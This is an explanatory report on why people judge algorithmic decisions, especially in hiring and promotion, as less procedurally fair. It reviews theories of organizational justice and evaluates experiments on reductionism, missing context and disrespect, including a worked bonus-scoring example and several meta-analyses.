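# Perceived procedural fairness of algorithmic decisions: why people judge AI as less fair when it ignores qualitative context

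## What makes a procedure seem fair, and how a scoring rule leaves context out

Employers, banks, courts and public agencies use algorithms to make decisions about people, or to prepare decisions that an official then approves. Such an algorithm takes in data about a person and returns a score, a ranking or a verdict. It can be a short points formula or a large AI model. Computer scientists usually define the fairness of these systems by properties of their output, such as equal selection rates for men and women. Researchers who study perceived fairness look at how people judge a decision, including how it was made. Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* that a system may meet the technical criteria and still seem unjust to the people it affects.

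People often rate the same decision as less fair when they learn that an algorithm made it. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) report this result in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*. In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) found the same effect in a US survey experiment on decisions about jobs and unemployment, and they call it the algorithmic penalty. The broadest evidence comes from personnel decisions. *A meta-analysis on reactions to algorithmic decision-making in human resource management*, by Moritz, Pomrehn and colleagues, pooled 365 results from 53 studies with 24,578 participants and found that algorithmic decisions were associated with lower ratings of justice, fairness and trust.

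People do not always judge AI as less fair than humans. In one experiment in *For Me or Against Me?*, participants judged an AI system fairer than a human resources manager when the decision was unfavourable, and saw no difference when it was favourable. People's general views also differ. In *Procedural Fairness as Stepping Stone for Successful Implementation of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Hoeppner and Samek (2024) report that some respondents think it unfair to decide important matters from past data at all, while others consider algorithms impartial by definition. The evidence is also geographically narrow. Of the 39 studies that Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 23 took place in the United States alone, compared with one in South Korea and one in China.

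### Four kinds of fairness

Someone denied a promotion might complain that a weaker colleague got the job, that the panel never opened the file, that the manager was rude, or that nobody would explain the decision. Organizational psychologists have a name for each complaint, and *Organizational Justice* (Colquitt, 2012) traces how the field came to distinguish them.

The earliest work dealt only with the fairness of outcomes, called distributive justice. In the 1960s the psychologist J. Stacy Adams proposed that people compare the ratio of what they get to what they put in with somebody else's ratio. Later writers added that equal shares, or shares according to need, can also seem fair when the aim is group harmony or personal welfare. In the 1970s researchers turned to procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is reached. In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag noticed in a study of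 recruitment that a procedure also involves an encounter between people, which can go well or badly whatever the rules are. Researchers eventually divided the fairness of that encounter into interpersonal fairness, which concerns respect and propriety, and informational fairness, which concerns honest and adequate explanation.

The four kinds of fairness are distinct in statistical tests but far from independent. Colquitt reports correlations in the .50s between outcome and procedural fairness, and in the .60s between procedural and informational fairness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A person who thinks the procedure was bad tends to rate the explanation lower too. A study that asks about only one kind of fairness may therefore be measuring any of the others.

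Judging a procedure fair also differs from liking its result, and hundreds of studies support that distinction, but the result still affects the judgement. Kravitz, Stone-Romero and Ryer asked students about an appeal procedure. Those who thought its outcome was more favourable to the student also thought the procedure followed the rules of justice more closely. This is the main reason a fair comparison of human and algorithmic decisions has to hold the outcome constant.

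The scheme needs some adapting to apply to algorithms. Starke and colleagues interpret interpersonal fairness as not using protected data and respecting privacy, which is very different from the courtesy Bies and Moag had in mind. A formula can't be polite or rude. Whether people can still find it disrespectful is an open question, but the relational model of E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler suggests they can, because it holds that people look to a procedure for signs of their standing in a group.

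### Rules for a fair procedure

The most widely used account of procedural fairness comes from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who in 1980 proposed that people judge a procedure by six rules:

- Consistency: the procedure treats everyone alike, and does so over time.
- Bias suppression: the decision maker's self-interest and prejudices stay out of it.
- Accuracy: the decision rests on good and sufficient information.
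- Correctability: someone can change or reverse a mistaken decision.
- Representativeness: the procedure reflects the concerns of the people it affects.
- Ethicality: the procedure fits accepted moral standards, so it does not rely on deception or spying, for example.

Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, apply the six criteria to hiring algorithms. They take correctability to cover both a person's ability to have wrong data replaced and an audit committee's power to demand changes once a system is in use.

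A second account, a few years older, comes from *Procedural Justice* (1975), by the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. According to a review by Diamond and Zeisel, the book describes laboratory experiments comparing the adversary trials of Britain and America, where the parties present their own cases, with the inquisitorial trials of continental Europe, where the court does more of the inquiry. Thibaut and Walker concluded that disputants consider a procedure fair when they can present their side, an opportunity researchers now call voice. In *An integrative framework*, Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) distinguish two forms of control in the theory. Process control is the chance to present evidence before the decision, and decision control is a say in the decision itself. An employee who can submit a statement to a bonus committee but has no say in its decision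 has only process control.

MacCoun's *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) reviews the three decades of research that followed and describes the finding that citizens care enormously about process. None of that research establishes what people will do when the rules of fair procedure conflict, as they often do with algorithms. A formula with fixed weights can improve consistency because it applies the same standard to every case. It can also help suppress bias because flattery doesn't affect it, the point behind the title *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, although a system trained on biased past decisions can consistently repeat the bias. The same formula is less accurate if its inputs leave out facts that matter in a case, and less representative if the people it scores had no part in choosing what counts.

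A procedure can seem fairer when it uses less information. Morse and colleagues asked 575 full-time workers in the United States to imagine applying for a job at a company that used a hiring algorithm. Some read about an algorithm that left out age, gender, race and similar attributes. Others read about one that met a statistical standard of equal treatment between groups, and a control group read about no safeguard. Participants rated the algorithm that left out these attributes as procedurally fairer than the control, but they did not rate the algorithms that met a statistical standard as fairer. The preference is technically doubtful, since other variables can carry the same information as the missing ones. But it shows that people distinguish between facts a procedure should ignore and facts it should use, and the complaint about missing context concerns the second kind.

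### A score of 74

Suppose a company ranks its staff for bonuses with a rule that has two inputs, each scored out of 100:

total = 0.8 × sales + 0.2 × mentoring

One employee has a sales score of 70 and a mentoring score of 90. The rule gives 56 + 18 = 74. But the sales score tracks sales over the calendar year, and the employee was on sick leave for three months, so the 70 reflects nine months of work. At a yearly rate that is 70 × 12/9, or 93.3, and the total becomes 74.7 + 18 = 92.7. The employee's actual sales are the same in both calculations, and the totals differ only because the second takes the sick leave into account when interpreting the sales score.

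The rule can miss that fact in two ways, which *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) calls quantification and decontextualization.

Quantification means turning a person's qualities into numbers, or leaving out those that have none. Here, the mentoring score represents a year of patient help to junior colleagues as a 90, while the rule leaves out sick leave entirely. Adjusting the weights cannot fix that omission. If a colleague also scored 70 for sales and 90 for mentoring but worked all twelve months, any formula that uses only those two scores must give both people the same total.

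Decontextualization means counting each fact separately, without letting one change how another is read. Imagine that the company adds a column for months of leave but the sales figure still enters at face value. The leave is now on record and the 70 is still a 70. The company could try to compensate by adding points for every month away. To lift this employee from 74 to 92.7 it would need about 6.2 points a month. But someone with a sales score of 30 and the same three months of leave should gain only 8 points from the yearly rate, and would gain nearly 19 from the fixed bonus. The correction depends on the sales figure itself, so the rule has to combine the two columns:

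total = 0.8 × sales × 12 / (12 − months of leave) + 0.2 × mentoring

In this report, "qualitative context" means facts that are hard to put into numbers, such as a grieving employee's loss of confidence, and facts that change what the numbers mean. The three months of sick leave are the second kind, even though they are easy to count. Newman and colleagues use "reductionism" to mean the quantification and decontextualization that people perceive in a decision procedure.

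Ignoring context is a property of the scoring rule, whether a person or a computer applies it. A human manager who fills in a rigid points form will also arrive at 74. The repair in the example took one multiplication and one division, which a computer can do more reliably than a manager can. Starke and colleagues also note that some kinds of machine learning, such as neural networks, are better suited than a simple linear formula to capturing how variables work together. The claim that people expect algorithms in particular to ignore context is about psychology, and it needs evidence.

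The score of 92.7 is also uncertain, because it assumes that the employee would have sold at the same pace in the missing months. If the leave fell in a slack season that normally brings in a tenth of the year's sales, the better estimate for sales is 70/0.9, or 77.8, and the total score is about 80. Two conscientious managers could defend different figures, and a third could use the leave as an excuse to reward a friend. Letting one fact change how another is interpreted allows some discretion, so making scores more accurate can also make them less consistent. Voice, here the employee's chance to explain the leave, will not change the score unless the rule, or a person with authority over it, has some way to use the explanation.

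### How researchers measure perceived fairness

Most studies measure perceived fairness by asking participants to read about a decision and rate their agreement with several statements, typically from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers then average the ratings. A typical item from Newman and colleagues states that the process for making personnel decisions is fair. To measure quantification, they used "I feel like this evaluation process would just reduce me to a number". To measure decontextualization, they used "This evaluation process appropriately takes into account how all the factors fit together", and treated disagreement as a sign of decontextualization.

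These scales are less precise than their names suggest. One of the four fairness items in that questionnaire asks whether the outcomes are fair, so the average mixes procedural with outcome fairness. The word "appropriately" in the decontextualization item already prompts respondents to make a value judgment. Starke and colleagues found that definitions and measures vary widely across the field, and some computer science studies take procedural fairness to mean only the choice of input data. A score of 4.2 may therefore mean very different things in two studies, so differences within a study are more informative.

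The usual design is the vignette experiment, in which people rate randomly varied descriptions of a situation. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023), for example, used vignettes about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and varied how much of the decision a machine made. Because participants are assigned versions at random, a difference in average ratings must come from the wording or from chance, and statistical tests can bound the role of chance. The design has two weaknesses. Most participants have nothing at stake, and they fill in details the text leaves out. If a vignette mentions only "an algorithm" and "a manager", one reader may picture a crude formula and an attentive boss, and that guess becomes part of the measured effect.

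A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between two options whose features vary independently. A participant might see two ways of deciding on housing benefit that differ in who decides, how often errors occur, how long it takes and whether there is an appeal. Suppose that, over thousands of such choices, people pick options with a human decision maker 56 per cent of the time and options with an algorithm 44 per cent of the time. Having a human decide then raises the chance that an option is chosen by 12 percentage points, averaged over the other features, and this effect can be compared with that of a lower error rate. The comparison depends on the range of error rates shown, because a difference between 5 and 6 per cent will seem to matter less than one between 5 and 30 per cent.

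To compare results across scales, researchers convert them into effect sizes. A common one, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In one experiment by Newman and colleagues, readers gave managers' decisions an average fairness rating of 4.92 and an algorithm's 4.21, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which makes d 0.50. If the answers follow a bell curve, the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal, and a randomly chosen reader of the manager version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the algorithm version about 64 times in 100.

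A mediation analysis tests whether a measured belief accounts for an effect. Suppose the word "algorithm" lowers fairness ratings by 0.7 points and lowers belief that the process considered context by 0.9 points. Suppose also that, among people who read the same version, fairness ratings are 0.4 points higher for each extra point of that belief. The belief would then account for 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 points, or about half of the gap. But the experimenters randomly assigned only the word, so the belief may not have caused the lower ratings. Someone who dislikes being judged by a machine may call the process unfair and then, out of the same dislike, agree that it ignores context, and the calculation would give the same result. Researchers could run a stronger test by manipulating the belief directly, such as by telling half the readers that the algorithm adjusts sales for sick leave, and checking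 whether the gap shrinks.

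## The view that algorithms are thought to decide on incomplete information

Google's People Analytics team, set up in about 2007, hoped to base all of the company's decisions about staff on data. It soon turned to promoting software engineers. Committees of senior engineers met twice a year to work through hundreds of nominations, and the team built a formula to take over some of the work. According to Quartz's *Google came up with a formula for deciding who gets promoted*, the formula was stable from one round to the next, and the team thought it could decide almost a third of the cases. The engineers hated it, and Google never used it to decide a promotion. In a talk covered by Business Insider India's *Google Wrote An Equation For Deciding Which Engineers Should Get Promoted* (2014), Prasad Setty, who led the team, concluded that it "should let people make people decisions".

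Newman and colleagues open their paper with this episode, in which people who build algorithms for a living refused one that seemed to work. It fits their theory less well than it first appears to, because the engineers who objected sat on the committees and made the decisions themselves. Setty recalled their complaint almost ten years later in *In First Person*, an interview for SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. They were worried about answering for a decision, and did not want to "hide behind a black box" when a colleague asked why a promotion had been refused. Setty did not report what the candidates for promotion thought.

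Setty's figure of 90 per cent accuracy means only that the formula matched a committee's decision in 90 per cent of the cases it handled. Out of 1,000 nominations, it would have handled about 300, and about 30 of those nominees would have received a different answer from the one the committee gave.

Decision-makers have their own reasons to resist an algorithm, such as wanting to keep control or justify their role. The candidates they evaluate have no control to lose, and might welcome a formula because a human evaluator could hold a grudge. Newman and colleagues set out to explain why candidates would object too.

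### From numbers to unfairness

On this view, people assume that an algorithm works on numbers. Personality, intentions and potential have no obvious numerical form, and even if they can be converted into numbers, most people would struggle to say how. They therefore expect the algorithm to leave these things out or use a poor substitute (quantification). They then infer that it will misinterpret the facts it does have because it lacks their context (decontextualization). People judge the decision unfair because they think it rests on incomplete information, which violates Leventhal's accuracy rule.

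On this view, people can find an algorithm's decision unfair without disliking machines. They can accept that the algorithm is consistent and unbiased but still object that it lacked relevant information, just as a litigant can accept that a judge is impartial but complain that the judge read only half the file. The theory also explains why removing bias isn't enough to make a decision seem fair. Replacing a manager with an algorithm removes the manager's prejudices, but also what the manager knew about the employee's year.

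Newman and colleagues accept that people may be wrong about what algorithms can do. They cite research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954 in which simple statistical models predicted outcomes better than experts did, for example in psychiatric diagnosis and parole. A formula can predict well from very little information, but someone who knows this may still feel that important facts about them were ignored.

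The complaint predates the theory. Newman and colleagues cite 2003 research on job candidates who reacted badly to structured recruitment when it made them feel like "a number". *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a paper on perceptions of justice in algorithmic decisions, takes its title from a similar complaint.

If the theory is right, people should judge algorithms as less fair specifically because they neglect qualitative facts. They should also object when a human decides by numbers, and they should remain sceptical of an algorithm even when they learn that it has the qualitative facts. Four of the five experiments that Newman and colleagues ran are directly relevant to the theory, and the other is about decisions that humans and algorithms share.

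### More factors, but fewer of the right kind

The first experiment told participants very little about how workers were chosen. The researchers recruited 199 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each read that a company was promoting or laying off half its workforce, and that either division managers or an algorithm had chosen the workers by taking into account "a variety of factors". The average fairness ratings, given earlier, were 4.92 for managers and 4.21 for the algorithm. Participants considered promotions fairer than layoffs, but the gap between managers and the algorithm did not detectably differ between promotions and layoffs.

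Participants then rated how much each of six considerations had entered into the decision. The algorithm and the managers had about the same average ratings for profitability, hours worked and client billing (5.07 and 5.00), but the algorithm averaged lower for leadership skills, attitude toward clients and potential (4.53 and 5.43). Yet participants estimated that the algorithm had considered more factors in total (7.46 and 5.98). They apparently pictured a system that took in plenty of information but gave less attention to qualities that are hard to count.

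This is good evidence for the theory, because people who simply disliked algorithms would probably have rated them lower on everything, including the number of factors. As expected, perceived fairness was more strongly correlated with the belief that the process considered qualitative factors (.51) than with the belief that it considered quantitative ones (.19). In a statistical model that included both beliefs, only the qualitative one still predicted perceived fairness.

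But the results are milder than Newman and colleagues' summary that people "simply do not believe that algorithms apply to qualitative factors". The algorithm's average of 4.53 is above the middle of the 1 to 7 scale, so the typical participant thought the algorithm gave some consideration to leadership and potential, though less than a manager would.

Another serious explanation is that people distrust whatever is unusual. Participants rated how typical each process was from 0 to 100, and the algorithm scored 38 while the managers scored 67. This difference of 1.1 standard deviations is more than twice the difference in fairness, and people who thought a process typical also tended to think it fair. When Newman and colleagues controlled for typicality in their mediation analysis, the belief about qualitative factors still accounted for part of the fairness gap. The size of that part is very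 uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.48 points out of a gap of 0.71.

A rough calculation from the published averages and correlations suggests that the rival explanation, perceived typicality, would account for about four-fifths of the fairness gap if taken alone, and perceived attention to qualitative factors for about three-fifths. The two shares add up to more than the whole because the beliefs overlap. The researchers did not measure typicality in their other experiments, so it could be contributing to those gaps too. If unfamiliarity causes most of the gap, the gap should shrink as algorithmic decisions become routine, whether or not the algorithms consider context.

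### Telling people that the algorithm has the facts

If people judge algorithms as less fair for neglecting qualitative facts, telling them that an algorithm uses those facts should make it seem fairer. Newman and colleagues tested this in the largest experiment, at a private university in the United States whose staff knew that personnel practices were going to change but not how. The researchers emailed more than 13,000 employees. About one in six took part, and 1,654 completed the survey.

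Each employee read about a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs, raises and pay cuts. An organizational chart showed either a "Human Resources Algorithm" or a "Human Resources Team" in charge. Half of the employees read that the process used factors such as profitability to the university, hours worked and project completion rate. The other half read that it used leadership skills, attitudes toward others and potential for growth.

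Because the researchers assigned the type of factor at random, they could measure its effect directly. Average perceived fairness was 3.30 when the process emphasized numbers and 3.58 when it emphasized qualities (d = 0.18). The experiment gave no sign that the effect was smaller when a human team was in charge. It is the best causal evidence for the first step of the theory, that people think it less fair to be judged on things that are easy to count. But the two lists of factors differ in other ways. Profitability to a university is a rather cold criterion and potential for growth a flattering one, so some employees may have been reacting to the university's values and not to quantification.

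Who made the decision mattered less. Fairness ratings averaged 3.35 for the algorithm and 3.52 for the team (d = 0.11). If one reader were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the team would give the higher rating only about 53 times in 100, compared with 64 for the managers in the first experiment. All of these averages are below the midpoint of 4, so on average employees rated the process as more unfair than fair, whoever ran it.

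Newman and colleagues found no sign that naming qualitative criteria narrowed the gap between algorithm and team, which is a difficulty for the theory. They suggest that people accept that the algorithm has the facts but doubt that it can tell how those facts fit together. That could be right, but the researchers did not measure decontextualization in this experiment, and one would expect the same result if people objected to algorithms for some reason unrelated to information.

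The result is also weaker evidence than it looks, in either direction. Suppose the gap had been about 0.34 points with numerical criteria and zero with qualitative ones. With four equal groups and answers this spread out, the experiment would have had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting that change, and it would probably have missed a halving of the gap. Information about context may therefore help a good deal, and the experiment may have been too small to show it.

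Employees also rated how attached they would feel to the university if it adopted the process. Commitment averaged 3.63 with the algorithm and 3.80 with the team (d = 0.16). Newman and colleagues attribute the lower commitment to perceived unfairness, and their mediation analysis supports a link. But the effect on commitment is larger than the effect on fairness, so unfairness is unlikely to be the whole reason. No policy changed, so it is unknown whether any of these employees would have left.

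The researchers found no difference by gender or ethnicity in the size of these effects, although people who have more to fear from biased managers might be expected to see the algorithm differently.

### An algorithm that watches the explanation

The fourth experiment added a way for employees to put their sales figures in context. The researchers asked 197 undergraduates to read about performance reviews in a sales department, where each employee records a short video about the year's achievements and difficulties. Either a manager or an algorithm then evaluates the video along with the sales figures, customer surveys, overtime, help given to coworkers and potential. Both versions of the process therefore included voice and took account of qualitative facts.

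Students still rated the algorithm's reviews as less fair than the manager's (3.87 against 4.35, d = 0.39). They thought the algorithm would do more than the manager to reduce employees to numbers (4.80 against 4.03) and take facts out of context (3.85 against 3.30). A lack of detail about the process can't easily explain these differences, because both groups read the same long list of inputs.

Newman and colleagues used these answers in a preregistered analysis to test whether the word "algorithm" raised the belief in quantification, whether that belief went with a belief in decontextualization, and whether that in turn went with lower fairness ratings. The full chain accounted for between 0.11 and 0.35 points of a gap of 0.48. A path through decontextualization without quantification was statistically indistinguishable from zero. So, as the theory predicts, the students who doubted the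 algorithm's grasp of context seem to have been mostly those who thought it quantified people.

The order of the beliefs is still an assumption, because participants reported all of them in one sitting. A person could just as well first believe that a process misses the context and then conclude that it treats people as numbers. Dislike of the algorithm could also come before both beliefs. This is a common doubt about mediation analyses, and the wording of the questions makes it hard to dismiss here. For one of the quantification items, participants were asked whether the process would "adequately recognize" a person's qualities, and someone who already considers the process unfair is unlikely to say yes.

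The experiments also do not test very directly whether people believe algorithms use inaccurate information, because Newman and colleagues did not ask participants how accurate or complete the information behind a decision was. The closest measure was an item in the sales experiment about whether "some information about my performance would be lost". Responses to the item about being reduced to a number could equally reflect feeling insulted, and the researchers name disrespect as a mechanism for future work to examine.

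The average answers again suggest mild doubts. The average of 3.85 on the decontextualization scale is slightly below the midpoint, so students on average leaned towards agreeing that the algorithm would consider the facts in context, but they had more confidence in the manager.

### An interview that participants expected to give

In most of these experiments, participants judged how someone else was treated. The theory is about people who are subject to a decision themselves, and only the last experiment gave participants a result they had reason to care about.

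The researchers told 213 undergraduates that they would record a five-minute video interview, and that top scorers would be shortlisted for real interviews and job opportunities. Some students read that a proprietary algorithm would score the videos, and others that human resources professionals would. Half of each group also read that the evaluator would give equal weight to content (the quality of past accomplishments, ideas and vocabulary) and non-verbal cues (facial expressions, posture and tone of voice). The students had eight minutes to prepare, and then rated the process. The researchers then blamed a technical fault and sent them home without recording any videos.

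Overall, students did not rate the algorithm as less fair than the human evaluators. Only those who had read the criteria did (d = 0.50). Reading the criteria raised perceived fairness when a human would apply them (d = 0.46) but not when an algorithm would. Ratings of decontextualization followed the same pattern. Newman and colleagues take this to mean that people doubt an algorithm can use the right information even when it has it.

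That reading is quite plausible. Both groups read the same criteria, so the students can't have thought that the algorithm was missing an input. Many of the criteria also call for interpretation, and someone might understandably trust a person more than a program to recognize an insightful idea.

It does not explain the other half of the result, though, in which students who read only that an algorithm would score them rated it about as fair as the unnamed human. These students could have assumed the worst, as the Mechanical Turk participants apparently did with a similarly bare description. Newman and colleagues chose the scenario because they expected it to seem particularly unfair without details, and being judged on a short video by a stranger may have seemed bad enough to hide any difference between the algorithm and the human. If so, how much less fair algorithms seem depends heavily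 on how people imagine the human alternative. Unlike a division manager, who presumably knows the staff, a stranger watching a video knows nothing else about the candidate.

The criteria may also have meant different things in the two versions. People read each other's faces all the time, but they may see a computer that scores facial expressions as intrusive or as guessing. Students could then have thought less of the algorithm for using the wrong information, which would cancel any improvement in their opinion from knowing more. If people object to reductionism, it is odd that the paragraph helped the human evaluators, since a fixed half-and-half weighting works like a scoring formula. Students may have assumed that a person would use judgement anyway.

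The experiment had only about 53 students in each of its four groups. For the main comparisons, a difference this large would arise by chance between 1 and 2 per cent of the time. That is reasonable evidence from a preregistered study, but the pattern would need to be replicated before one could rely on it.

### Evidence from other decisions

Later research has mostly tested the theory indirectly, by studying other decisions and asking other questions, rather than repeating these experiments. The general finding that people judge algorithmic decisions as less fair has held up fairly well. The meta-analysis by Moritz and colleagues supports it for personnel decisions, and Mok and colleagues found the same for risk assessments, even though the human and algorithmic assessments were equally accurate and equally biased against subgroups. Neither result shows that beliefs about missing information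 are the cause.

If people think algorithms are less fair because algorithms miss context, they should object to them more in hiring than in scheduling work, where human qualities matter less. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an online experiment by Lee in the United States that found this pattern. Participants judged algorithms and humans about equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but judged algorithms less fair at hiring and evaluating workers, partly because they thought algorithms lacked intuition. Moritz and colleagues also examined the type of task, but do not list it among the conditions on which reactions depended. Their studies all concern personnel management, where perhaps even routine tasks seem personal.

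However, Koch-Bayram (2023), in *Algorithms in personnel selection*, calls the evidence on employees' reactions divergent and cites two studies that found positive effects of algorithmic decisions. One of these, by Marcinkowski and colleagues, is about university admissions, where the theory would predict a large penalty for algorithms because admissions officers read about an applicant's character and circumstances.

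The meta-analysis *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, by Xin Qin and colleagues, covers a much wider range of decisions, from medical diagnosis to restaurant service, and includes the experiments by Newman and colleagues. The meta-analysis draws on 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025). Its central claim is that people prefer AI when they see it as more capable than humans and see no need for personalization, and otherwise prefer humans. For example, a patient may want a human doctor even if an AI is better at recognizing skin cancer, because the patient thinks the decision requires understanding their circumstances.

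One version of the analysis splits the studies at the median on both measures. Positive numbers mean participants preferred AI, and negative numbers mean they preferred humans.

| | Low need for personalization | High need for personalization |
|---|---|---|
| High AI capability | d = 0.20 | d = −0.36 |
| Low AI capability | d = −0.70 | d = −0.40 |

The top row fits the theory. When AI seemed good at the job, people mildly preferred it for decisions that called for little personalization, but preferred humans for decisions that called for more. The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the theory, because when the AI seemed less capable, people strongly preferred humans even for decisions that called for little personalization. Leaving out eight outliers brings the two figures in the bottom row closer together, at −0.47 and −0.36, but the preference for humans remains. Fear of missing context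 can't be the only reason people prefer humans, since doubts about the AI's competence seem to be enough.

The analysis provides limited evidence about fairness for two reasons. It combines many kinds of reaction, such as trust and willingness to use a system. It also relies on coders' ratings of each decision for AI capability and need for personalization, as MIT Sloan explains. These ratings may not match what the original participants thought, and decisions that call for personalization probably differ from the rest in other ways, such as how much is at stake.

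The experiments by Newman and colleagues also predate the release of ChatGPT by more than two years. The journal received the paper in April 2018 and the final revision in March 2020. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed two decades of experiments on consumers' reactions to AI and found a modest average aversion (d = −0.21). They argue that this resistance is changing quickly and is often an artifact of how researchers study it. The first step of the reductionism theory looks especially vulnerable to such change, because someone who has asked a chatbot to comment on a cover letter has less reason to assume that a computer can only deal with numbers. If that assumption is what makes algorithmic decisions seem unfair, they should seem less unfair as people give it up, at least for systems that they think work like a chatbot.

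## The view that being scored by a machine feels disrespectful

A second view holds that people treat a decision procedure as evidence of what an organization thinks of them. They feel slighted when nobody considers them as individuals, even if the result is accurate. Suppose the company in the bonus example fixes its rule, and the employee who was on sick leave now gets the score a careful manager might have given. If people object only to missing information, this employee has little left to object to. On the second view, the employee may still object because nobody at the company thought about their year.

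### Treatment as evidence of standing

The idea draws on Lind and Tyler's relational model. Thibaut and Walker had argued that people value voice mainly because it gives them control over the result, but people can also value a hearing that has no chance of changing it. Lind and Tyler's explanation is that people care about their place in the groups they belong to, such as a workplace or a country. They rarely learn directly how others regard them, so they infer it from how authorities treat them. According to the summary of the model in Urbanska, Pehrson and Turner's *Authority Fairness for All?*, fair treatment by an authority affirms the standing of people who identify with it.

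The model focuses on three features of treatment: whether the authority seems to mean well (trust), whether it avoids favouritism (neutrality), and whether it treats people with courtesy and regard for their rights (standing). Huo, Binning and Molina (2010), in *The Interplay between Fairness and the Experience of Respect*, divide respect into inclusion (belonging to the group) and status within it. De Cremer and Tyler note that newcomers to an organization give particular weight to such signs because they are unsure where they stand. Job applicants have even less information about where they stand.

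Not all three features count against algorithms, since a formula ought to do well on neutrality. It also isn't obvious why anyone should feel insulted by something that can't be rude. One answer is that the insult comes from the organization that chose the formula, much as a printed condolence card from a close friend can hurt. Fritts and Cabrera (2021) make a philosophical argument of this kind in *AI recruitment algorithms and the dehumanization problem*. They argue that dehumanizing the hiring process, by which they mean removing the human presence from it, may damage the relationship between an employer and its employees or applicants.

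The relational model also predicts that people care more about how an authority treats them when they identify with the group it represents. An impersonal promotion decision should therefore bother a loyal employee more than an impersonal passport gate bothers a tourist.

Researchers dispute whether standing is the motive. *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice* tested the alternative that trust, neutrality and standing matter partly because they help people get what they want. Salvadorans evaluated their government and a procedure for seeking redress when someone had violated their rights. The three features were related to judgements of procedural fairness through concerns about both outcomes and relationships. That makes sense, since an official who respects you is also more likely to correct a mistake in your file. A person who says an algorithm was disrespectful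 may therefore be partly worried about the result.

### Four studies of respectful treatment

The most direct evidence on algorithms comes from Chun, De Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *What algorithmic evaluation fails to deliver*. They ran four studies in which Americans rated, from 1 to 5, how respectful an evaluation was and how free of bias. The averages were:

| Evaluation | Respect: AI | Respect: human | Unbiasedness: AI | Unbiasedness: human |
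|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real interviews, separate groups | 3.91 | 4.61 | 3.88 | 4.39 |
| Real interviews with both evaluators | 3.80 | 4.30 | 3.68 | 3.96 |
| Imagined performance report | 2.59 | 3.53 | 3.23 | 3.48 |
| Imagined review, AI or senior executive | 3.04 | 3.49 | 3.27 | 3.51 |

For the first study, the researchers recruited 98 people who had had a job interview with an AI in the past year and 99 who had been interviewed by a human over Zoom. They chose Zoom so that handshakes and other in-person courtesies would not favour the human interviewers. People interviewed by an AI felt less respected (d = −0.85), although their average rating of 3.91 means that most felt fairly well treated.

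Nobody assigned these people to their interviews, so the two groups may differ in ways that have nothing to do with AI. The AI interviews were shorter and for better-paid jobs. The groups also differed in how many people got a job offer, and people with an offer gave higher ratings for respect. Chun and colleagues write that offers were more common after AI interviews, but their table of correlations shows they were less common. The table is probably right, because if the AI group had received more offers, adjusting for them should have widened the gap in respect. In their regressions, the gap is 0.80 points before adjustment, slightly more than the averages imply, and falls to 0.62 after adjustment for offers and other features of the interview.

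The second study avoids most of these problems. It used 195 people who had met both an AI evaluator and a human one while interviewing for the same job. The researchers randomly assigned each person to recall one of the two and describe the questions, the answers and how it had felt. People who recalled the AI part gave lower ratings for respect (d = −0.61). However, the study still compares a conversation with a person to an encounter with a machine, so a candidate may have felt respected because the interviewer nodded and laughed, regardless of who did the scoring.

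In the third study, which involved no conversation, the researchers asked 403 people to imagine that an employee of an investment bank had received a performance report, written either by an algorithm or by the employee's supervisor. The gap in respect was again large (d = −0.82). Half of the participants imagined being the employee and half imagined an employee called Jason, but the gap was almost the same in both groups (0.98 and 0.92 points). This is slightly at odds with the relational model, in which people look for signs of their own standing. The participants who imagined Jason may have put themselves in his place, or they may hold a general belief about how employers ought to treat people.

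A supervisor knows the employee and may be a friend, so the fourth study used a senior vice-president at an insurance company instead. The gap in respect among its 198 participants was less than half as large (d = −0.37). The drop suggests that part of what people miss is being judged by their own manager, rather than by a human in general, though the two scenarios differ in other ways too.

The fourth study also measured individualized consideration, the sense that the evaluation took one's own characteristics into account. Research on medical AI calls a similar worry uniqueness neglect. Participants rated the AI 2.74 on this measure and the executive 3.23. In a mediation analysis, individualized consideration accounted for 0.32 points of the 0.45-point gap in respect, or about 70 per cent. The confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.56, so the true share could be anywhere from a fifth of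 the gap to all of it.

### Can respect be separated from bias and error?

Chun and colleagues conclude that disrespect is a more basic reaction to algorithms than suspicion of bias. They reason that people expect an algorithm to treat everyone the same way, so those it evaluates have more reason to feel overlooked than singled out. Pooling the four studies, they estimate an effect of −0.75 on respect and −0.35 on unbiasedness, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. Pooling assumes that all four studies estimate the same underlying effect, which is doubtful because the gap shrinks so much when the human evaluator is more distant. However, the effect on respect was larger in all four studies.

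They also compared people who gave similar ratings on one of the two scales. Among people who rated the evaluation as equally unbiased, those evaluated by AI still felt less respected, but AI no longer seemed more biased once the comparison was limited to people who felt equally respected.

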